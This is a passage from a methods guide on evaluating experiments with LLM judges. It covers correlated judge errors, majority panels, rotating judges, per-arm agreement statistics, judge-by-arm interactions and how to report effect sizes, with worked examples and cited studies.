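Making criteria clearer can raise agreement without improving accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics clarified without human labels. Agreement among the five judges rose, but their agreement with people did not. If Judge A and Judge B begin to agree after the team rewrites Draft 3, they may have adopted the same wrong reading.

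A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. When Norman and colleagues repeated identical comparisons, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Yet when they presented each pair in both orders, the judge chose the answer in one particular position 69% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured shared errors in their study of decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. One such model, Jev, and three language models graded seven sets of texts on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, as measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. On assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the labels. The gap was smallest on one of the sets of dialogue replies, where the figures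 were 0.61 and 0.50.

They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in total. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on those items (96.0%). To estimate the rate expected from independent errors, they counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%, so a general tendency to mark too low doesn't explain the overlap. A second decision model gave a similar result, 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

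Some of these "errors" may reflect doubtful labels. Of the 72 errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous. The overlap may be smaller for compliance, which is usually graded pass or fail rather than on a scale. On yes-or-no criteria for health conversations, the language models repeated 44.4% of the second decision model's confident errors, when 24.8% was expected. Even so, if Judge B agrees with one of Judge A's confident verdicts, that may add little evidence that the verdict is right.

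### Majority panels and rotating judges

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote also helps less when the judges make the same errors, just as asking one judge repeatedly helps less when it repeats its errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the average correlation between those records, φ. A panel of *k* judges is then worth about

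*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

On one set of items, the panel was right on 72.0% and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli needed the human labels to know which judge was best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the first set, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a team without labels.

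Panels have brought little improvement elsewhere too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) graded replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which a jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. The panel in *SLR-Eval* also didn't balance out its members' strictness.

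Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes from a single Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test set. Five votes raised the smallest version's accuracy by only 1.9 points. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation between errors alongside the number of judges.

Judges can also take turns. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns each response to one judge in a fixed rotation, so that every judge grades the same number. Each judge's average severity relative to the panel then cancels out of the overall score. With the same number of judge calls, a team can also grade more responses than if every judge graded each one.

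They tested this on 80 MT-Bench questions with five models, which also served as the judges. Each method had five judge calls per question for each model. The table shows how much each method's score varies, excluding the variation between questions, which is the same for all methods. σ_β² is the variance between a model's responses to one question, σ_γ² the variance between judges' average severities, σ_ε² the remaining variance and *N* the number of judge calls. The last column shows how often each method's top model differed from the full panel's.

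| Method | Variance of a model's score | Different model first |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ_γ² + (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/*N* | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²)/*N* | 33% |
| All five judges on each response | (5σ_β² + σ_ε²)/*N* | 27% |
| Rotation | (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/*N* | 20% |

With one judge, collecting more responses doesn't shrink the severity term. Rotation removes it only relative to the panel's average, so if all five judges are too lenient, the rotated score is too. Rotation also doesn't cancel the error when a judge is strict on some questions and lenient on others.

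Rotation suits a leaderboard better than it suits the reminder experiment. The team already has its 800 replies, so saving judge calls wouldn't give it more replies to grade. Only one judge would grade each reply, so the team couldn't measure agreement between the judges. It would also get a single blended estimate of the reminder's effect, even if the two judges disagreed about that effect. A team that rotates judges should have the same judge grade both replies to a user's message. Otherwise, the stricter judge could by chance grade more replies from one arm.

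### Agreement in each arm

Both judges grade every reply, and the team counts the results separately for each arm. Suppose the stiffer wording of replies in the reminder arm lowers Judge B's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.72 while its specificity stays at 0.95, and Judge A is equally accurate in both arms. If the judges' errors are independent given whether a reply actually complies, the team can expect these results, with counts rounded to whole replies.

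| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 183 | 192 |
| Only Judge A passes | 61 | 86 |
| Only Judge B passes | 17 | 15 |
| Both judges fail | 139 | 107 |
| Judge A's pass rate | 61% | 69.5% |
| Judge B's pass rate | 50% | 51.9% |
| Raw agreement | 80.6% | 74.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Combining the arms would give 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, but it would hide the difference between the arms. That difference comes from the number of replies that only Judge A passes, which rises from 61 to 86, while the number that only Judge B passes hardly changes.

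Judge B's lower sensitivity explains only part of the fall in kappa. The higher compliance with the reminder would have lowered kappa to 0.57 even if each judge had been equally accurate in both arms. It would have lowered raw agreement by less than a point, to 79.7%, so most of the fall in raw agreement comes from the change in Judge B.

The difference in agreement is 5.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 5.8 points either way, so the interval barely excludes zero. If Judge B had regraded only 100 replies per arm, the interval would have been about 11.5 points either way, and the team could easily have missed the difference. AC1 is 0.62 without the reminder and 0.52 with it, close to kappa because neither verdict is rare. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes a test of whether AC1 differs between groups such as these arms.

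When almost every response in an arm gets the same verdict, kappa for that arm can depend on a single response. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* reports agreement by arm, with 83 instructions in each. Kappa was 0.77 in the arm behind its main finding. In two others it was −0.01, because each judge passed only one response, and a different one. The judges therefore agreed on 81 of 83 responses in each of those two arms, or 97.6%, although the paper reports agreement above 98.8%. Readers can learn little about the judges from the negative kappas, and the pass counts would have made this clear.

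The team can't tell from a fall in agreement which judge changed. The 86 replies that only Judge A passes would look the same if Judge A had become too lenient. People could label every reply on which the judges disagree, about 180, but this would miss the errors that both judges make. The team therefore also needs human labels on replies where the judges agree, which the audit already provides for a sample from each arm.

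## When the effect size depends on the judge

Judges A and B agree less often on the replies written with the reminder than on those written without it. Their grades also give different estimates of the reminder's effect, which a team with only one judge would not have discovered. The reminder increases compliance by 8.5 percentage points according to Judge A's grades and by 1.9 points according to Judge B's.

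### How a judge's errors change the effect

Let *p*₀ be the true compliance rate without the reminder and *p*₁ the rate with it. A judge that is equally accurate in both arms, as the correction for judge errors assumed, measures the true effect times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, worked out what happens when accuracy differs. Suppose sensitivity is higher by *e* in the second arm and specificity is higher by *s*. The judge then passes an extra *e* × *p*₁ of that arm's replies, all of them compliant, and *s* × (1 − *p*₁) fewer non-compliant ones. So

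**measured effect = (*Se*₀ + *Sp*₀ − 1) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *e* × *p*₁ − *s* × (1 − *p*₁),**

where *Se*₀ and *Sp*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the first arm. The first term is the true effect on a smaller scale. The other two don't depend on the judge's overall accuracy, only on how much it changes between the arms.

The table applies the formula to the reminder experiment, where true compliance rises from 60% to 70%.

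| | Judge A | Judge B, equally accurate in both arms | Judge B, less sensitive with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without and with the reminder | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.72 |
| Specificity in both arms | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pass rate without the reminder | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate with the reminder | 69.5% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| Measured effect | 8.5 points | 7.5 points | 1.9 points |

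In the first two columns, the judges' pass rates are 11 or 12 points apart, but their effects differ by only 1 point. That difference disappears when the team divides each effect by the judge's own factor, because 8.5 / 0.85 and 7.5 / 0.75 are both 10. Two judges can therefore measure different effects even when each judge treats both arms the same way.

In the last column, Judge B's sensitivity is 8 points lower with the reminder. Since 70% of those replies comply, the drop removes 0.08 × 70 = 5.6 points from the 7.5. Dividing the remaining 1.9 by 0.75 gives 2.5, which is still far from 10.

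A true improvement can look like a decline. In Schultzberg's example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a change to an AI product raises its true pass rate by 2.0 points, to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the changed product's outputs, the measured pass rate changes by 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points.

Collecting more data does not help, because it reduces random error but not the bias. With 1,000 tasks per arm, the same 3-point loss of sensitivity makes a true improvement of 1.6 points look like a decline 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, this would happen about 99% of the time.

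Correcting the bias requires human labels from both arms. If the audit shows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ between the arms by at most some amount, the team can still calculate the range of possible true effects. In Schultzberg's example, where that amount is 3 points, a measured effect of −0.25 could come from a true effect anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2. If an audit of Judge A ruled out only differences above 10 points, the measured effect of 8.5 points could come from a true effect anywhere between about −2 and +22.

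### Two judges that agreed on a decline

DriftBench, the test in which models revise research proposals under pressure from a user, shows how far apart two judges' scores can be for the same change. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the same 1,057 proposals from 0 to 4 for adherence to the brief's constraints. Seven models wrote the proposals, some in a single turn and others after several rounds of pressure.

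| Judge | Average, single turn | Average, after pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.77 | 3.45 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.24 | 2.90 | −0.34 |

GPT-5.4's scores were on average 0.535 points lower than the other judge's, a gap larger than the effect of the pressure. Yet the two judges measured almost the same decline. A test for a difference between the effects they measured (a judge-by-arm interaction) found none (*p* = 0.565). For individual models, the judges' measured changes differed by at most 0.18 points.

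The same judges did show an interaction on another measure, how much more complicated a proposal was than the brief required (*p* = 0.033), so Kruthof reports only the direction of that effect. But complexity rose by an overall average of 1.49 points under one judge and 1.58 under the other, so a statistically detectable interaction can still matter little in practice.

The judges disagreed much more when Kruthof turned their adherence scores into a violation rate. Kruthof counted a proposal as a violation if it scored below 4 and the model could still restate the constraints correctly. Under pressure, GPT-5.4's proposals had a violation rate of 7.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 42.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The cut-off caused much of this gap, because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge would score many more proposals below 4. The model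 with the highest violation rate also depended on the judge. It was Llama 3.3 70B under Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under GPT-5.4.

Judges that agree about a change can also both be wrong about its size. People who did not know the model or the condition scored 67 of the proposals. Their average score fell by 1.11 points under pressure, compared with 0.42 in the study's original judging. In that judging, Opus graded every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 graded. There were only four human raters, including Kruthof, but combining their labels differently still gives a fall of 1.01, so the method of combining them does not explain the gap. The model judges understated the fall because they missed violations, and there were more to miss after the pressure.

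### Two judges that changed the conclusion

The judges agreed much less in *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. In 800 conversations with eight chatbots, a model played a user who became increasingly attached over up to 12 turns. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 ("boundary-maintaining") to 3 ("actively reinforcing") on seven kinds of behaviour. This scale rates conduct rather than testing whether a reply passes or fails an instruction, so the results can't show how often compliance experiments would have the same problem.

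The researchers preregistered the main comparisons, which tested each chatbot under three kinds of pressure: the simulated user treated it as a person, expressed affection for it, or relied on it for decisions. Comparing these conversations with ordinary ones gave 24 effects.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant increases, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Effects below zero, out of 24 | 1 | 8 |
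| Average overall score in ordinary conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Share of replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |

The conclusion changed for 10 of the 24 effects, and the sign changed for 7. Each of the 24 tests compares conversations with one chatbot, and within a single chatbot the rank correlation between the judges' overall scores averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.17 to 0.82. The correlation across all 800 conversations was higher, at 0.80, because the chatbots differed widely from one another. The judges could agree on which chatbots were more encouraging without agreeing on which conversations with a given chatbot were worse.

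Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two judges scored ordinary replies. GPT-5.2 gave them a 1 where Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0, which left GPT-5.2's scores less room to rise under pressure. They suspect that GPT-5.2 over-applied a rubric rule that assigns a 1 to routine sympathy for a distressed user.

A higher floor would shrink the effects but would not alone make them negative. Negative effects mean that GPT-5.2 must have scored some conversations under pressure lower than ordinary ones. One likely reason is that a chatbot that turns down a declaration of love clearly maintains a boundary and gets a 0, while a chatbot making small talk has no boundary to maintain and gets a 1, "neutral". This would fit the two Claude chatbots, which resisted the pressure most and had negative effects on all three measures under GPT-5.2. A compliance criterion could cause the same problem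 if it did not specify how to grade replies in which the issue never comes up.

Some of the ten changed conclusions may reflect only small differences between the judges, since an effect can be just significant under one judge and just miss significance under the other. The seven changes of sign are harder to dismiss, although some of those effects may be close to zero. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking of the eight chatbots as reliable (the judges' rankings correlated at 0.98) but the effect sizes as specific to the judge. The highest-scoring chatbot's average was 7.1 times the lowest under Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.4 times under GPT-5.2.

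### One violation rate, three judges

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested whether models follow the rules in published documents, including the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their own models. Three judge models graded the same 40 GPT-4o responses, one per test prompt about OpenAI's strictest rules. Claude Opus 4.5 found 14 violations (35.0%), Gemini 3.7 Flash found 9 (22.5%) and GPT-5.4 found 17 (42.5%).

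With only 40 responses, part of the spread could be chance. How much could be chance depends on how many responses each pair of judges disagreed on, which can't be worked out from the three rates. If GPT-5.4 flagged the 9 responses that Gemini flagged and 8 more, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on 16 responses, with 12 flagged only by GPT-5.4 and 4 only by Gemini, chance would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time. A study that compares judges should publish these paired counts.

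The three judges largely agreed on the order of the seven models tested. The Gemini and GPT judges produced the same order, which differed from the main judge's only by swapping two models 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. But the difference between judges' scores varied by model. The Gemini judge scored Gemma 2 9B 0.109 higher on compliance than the main judge did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.087 lower, so the gap between those two models changed by nearly 0.2.

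Researchers often justify using only one judge by arguing that its severity cancels out when it grades both sides of a comparison. Rhodes and Singer make this argument for their measure of how far compliance falls when a prompt puts a model under pressure, but they acknowledge that they have too little data to show that the cancellation happens. By Schultzberg's formula, it happens only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both sides, and even then the measured effect shrinks.

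### Where judges agreed

Judges have agreed much more closely in other studies, particularly on pass-or-fail compliance. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) asked models questions about images while a system message imposed a constraint, such as an output format. They repeated each of the 2,258 questions with a user message that told the model to ignore the constraint. Three judges graded the responses of nine models. The table shows the fall in compliance, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

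| Model | Judge: GPT-5-Mini | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.8 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.9 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 15.7 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.2 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 8.2 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

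Each model's effect varied by at most 5 points between judges, and the sign changed only for GPT-5.4, whose effects were all close to zero. The judges agreed less about which model complied most often overall. It was GPT-5.4 according to GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.7 according to GPT-4o.

The choice of constraints may explain some of this agreement. The researchers had removed any constraint that a model could not check objectively, and had favoured those the model ranked as easy to judge. Judges would probably agree less about a constraint such as "offer no advice the user did not ask for".

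The same three judges disagreed more about whether the answers were correct, which they scored from 0 to 1. For three of the nine models, average accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.3 points in GPT-5-Mini's scores when the user contradicted the system message, but rose by 1.0 to 3.1 points in the other two judges' scores. Yeo and Kim correctly report that all three judges ranked the models' accuracy almost identically, so judges can agree on the ranking and still disagree about whether a given model's accuracy rose or fell.

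*UNSPECIFIC*, which tests whether models follow 39 constraints when writing an article, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano as judges. The two Claude judges gave similar results, and GPT-5 Nano ranked the nine writing models similarly. The judges graded each article and a summary a quarter of its length, to see whether the article met the constraints in its main content or only in passing. In news articles by GPT-5 Mini, constraints were still met in the summary more often when they were drawn from two source articles instead of one. The increases were 8.0, 6.0 and 5.1 points under the three judges. These figures agree closely, given standard errors of up to about 5 points on each rate.

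But one comparison in the same study depends heavily on the judge. For news articles by Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three judges found that the full text met about 89% to 90% of the constraints from single sources. For the summaries, the two Claude judges put the figure at 26.9% and 24.2%, while GPT-5 Nano put it at 7.5%. The drop from article to summary was therefore 62.5 points under one Claude judge and 82.4 under GPT-5 Nano. Judges that agree on one kind of text can disagree on another, so they may also disagree about the effect of a treatment that makes replies shorter or stiffer.

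### Testing the difference between two effects

The reminder team has both judges' verdicts on all 800 replies, so it can calculate the effect under each judge from the same data. The 95% interval for the effect is 1.9 to 15.1 points under Judge A and −5.0 to 8.8 points under Judge B. Only Judge A's interval excludes zero, but the two intervals overlap. The team can't tell from either fact whether the effect differs between the judges, so it should test that difference directly.

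It can give each reply a score of 1 if only Judge A passes it, −1 if only Judge B does, and 0 if they agree. Without the reminder, 61 replies score 1 and 17 score −1, a total of 44. With it, 86 score 1 and 15 score −1, a total of 71. The interaction is (71 − 44) / 400, or 6.75 points, which matches the gap between 8.5 and 1.9 apart from rounding. To find its interval, the team resamples the data:

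1. Draw 400 user messages at random from the original 400, allowing repeats.
2. For each message drawn, take the reply from each arm and both judges' verdicts on it.
3. Calculate the effect under each judge, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing whole messages keeps each message's replies and verdicts together. If several messages came from the same user, the team should draw users instead. Kruthof's test likewise grouped proposals by brief, because proposals written from the same brief are not independent.

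A direct calculation that treats the arms as independent gives an interval of ±6.2 points, or about 0.5 to 13, which just excludes zero. If the team had treated the judges as grading different sets of replies, the interval would have been ±9.6 points, and they would have missed the interaction. The first interval is narrower because much of the random variation in the replies affects both judges and cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other.

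An interval that includes zero would not prove that the judges agree. If each judge were equally accurate in both arms, the expected difference would be 1 point and the interval about −5 to +7, so an experiment of this size can't show that two such judges agree to within 5 points. The team would need about 700 replies per arm to detect an interaction of 6.75 points four times out of five, and about 1,600 per arm to narrow the interval to ±3 points. The team should decide how large a difference would matter before it sees the results.

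When the test does find a difference, the team can correct each judge's effect by dividing it by that judge's (sensitivity + specificity − 1), as estimated from the human audit. If the corrected effects are close, the judges' different error rates explain the difference. If they remain far apart, at least one judge is probably more accurate in one arm than in the other, or the audit's estimates are off.

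### Checking floors and cut-offs

The team should also check the distribution of each judge's verdicts in each arm, because a judge that gives almost every reply the same verdict has little room to measure a change. If a judge passes 97% of replies without the reminder, the reminder can raise that rate by at most 3 points, however well it works. A stricter judge that passes 60% of the same replies leaves room for an increase of up to 40 points. The difference between the effects they measure might then come entirely from how strict each judge is.

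When judges give scores instead of verdicts, a constant difference in severity can become a judge-by-arm interaction once the team applies a pass mark. In the earlier example, a judge that scored replies 8, 6 or 3 found 85% compliance in both arms with a pass mark of 5. A second judge that scores every reply 2 points lower gives 6, 4 or 1. Only the 6s now pass, so compliance rises from 60% to 70% between the arms. Both judges measure the same change in the average score, but the effect on compliance is zero with the first judge and 10 percentage points with the second.

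A team that uses scores should therefore report how many replies received each score, by judge and arm. It should also report the effect at the planned cut-off and at the neighbouring ones. The main result must still come from the planned cut-off, because otherwise the team could choose whichever cut-off makes the effect look best.

Pass-or-fail judges have a cut-off too, but it is harder to see. Under Draft 3, the judge must answer "present" when unsure whether a sentence is a recommendation. If Judge B applies this rule more often to the stiff sentences in the reminder arm, it will fail more compliant replies there. The team can test this on spare replies from both arms by telling both judges to answer "absent" when unsure. If the gap between the effects they measure closes, borderline sentences are the likely cause. The main result should keep the original wording, since the human audit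 covers only that wording.

### Sending disputed replies to people

Only the replies on which the judges disagree contribute to the interaction. There are 179 of them, 78 without the reminder and 101 with it. Suppose people label them all, with these results:

| Judges' verdicts | People's verdict | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Judge A passes | compliant | 46 | 75 |
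| Only Judge A passes | non-compliant | 15 | 11 |
| Only Judge B passes | compliant | 10 | 10 |
| Only Judge B passes | non-compliant | 7 | 5 |

The labels show which judge is responsible. Judge B wrongly fails 46 of these replies without the reminder and 75 with it, whereas Judge A's errors fall from 25 to 21. The team can then read the 75 replies to see what they have in common, which may be a phrase the criterion should have covered.

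The labels also give a better estimate of the effect. The team counts a reply as compliant if both judges passed it, or if they disagreed and people judged it compliant. This gives 183 + 56 = 239 compliant replies without the reminder and 192 + 85 = 277 with it, an effect of 9.5 points. That is close to the true 10 because these two judges rarely make the same mistake. Frequent shared mistakes would make the estimate less accurate, so the team should use the audit sample to check how many of the shared verdicts are wrong.

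The rules of the human audit apply here too. The raters should also receive the disputed replies mixed with others, because someone who knows that two judges disagreed about a reply may look harder for a fault in it.

### What to claim

The conclusions the team can draw about the reminder depend on how much the judges agree. The margin in the table is the difference the team decided in advance would matter.

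| Result | What the judges' verdicts support |
|---|---|
| Both effects are clearly above zero, and the whole interval for their difference is within the margin | the direction and the approximate size |
| Both effects are clearly above zero, but they differ by more than the margin or the interval is too wide to tell | the direction, with the size given as a range |
| One interval includes zero, or the effects have opposite signs | neither the direction nor the size, unless human labels settle the matter |

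The effect of a conflicting user message on Qwen3-VL-8B varies little between the three judges, from 35.6 to 37.8 points. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a careful claim would be that compliance fell by 7 to 11 points, depending on the judge. A change of sign between judges matters little if every effect is small and has a narrow interval. For GPT-5.4, the scores from all three judges support the claim that the conflicting message made almost no difference.

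The reminder experiment falls in the third row because Judge B's interval includes zero. Both effects are positive, but that isn't enough for the team to call Judge A's result "confirmed". The team has to rely on the human labels, which support an effect of about the size Judge A measured.

Even when the judges agree on the effect size, the reported figure is still the effect as those judges measure it. If the audit is large enough, the team should also report the corrected effect. The team should name the main judge in advance, so that readers know which result it would have reported if the judges had agreed.

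### Averaging the judges or reporting each

Some studies combine their judges' results into one figure. *UNSPECIFIC* averages the rates from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano because each tends to favour models from its own developer. Averaging makes sense for a ranking if the two biases are opposite and similar in size. But it doesn't remove errors that both judges make, and it hides how much their results differ. For the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's news articles, the published average of 15.9% combines 24.2% under one judge and 7.5% under the other.

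In the reminder experiment, the effects the two judges measured average 5.2 points, about half the true effect. Neither judge measured an effect of that size. A reader who saw only the average could not tell whether both judges had measured about 5 points or one had measured 10 and the other 0.

Combining the verdicts on each reply leaves the team another choice that affects the result. If a reply passes only when both judges pass it, compliance rises from 183 to 192 replies, an effect of 2.3 points. If one judge's pass is enough, it rises from 261 to 293, an effect of 8 points. A team that wants a combined figure should therefore fix the rule before grading, and print it after the separate results. The report on the reminder could read:

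Compliance rose by 8.5 points (95% interval 1.9 to 15.1) when graded by Judge A, our main judge, and by 1.9 points (−5.0 to 8.8) when Judge B graded the same 800 replies. The effects differed by about 7 points (0.5 to 13). People who could not see the judges' verdicts or which arm each reply came from labelled all 179 replies on which the judges disagreed. With their labels for those replies and the judges' shared verdicts for the rest, compliance rose by 9.5 points (2.9 to 16.1). Most of the difference between the judges arose because Judge B failed more compliant replies with the reminder than without it.
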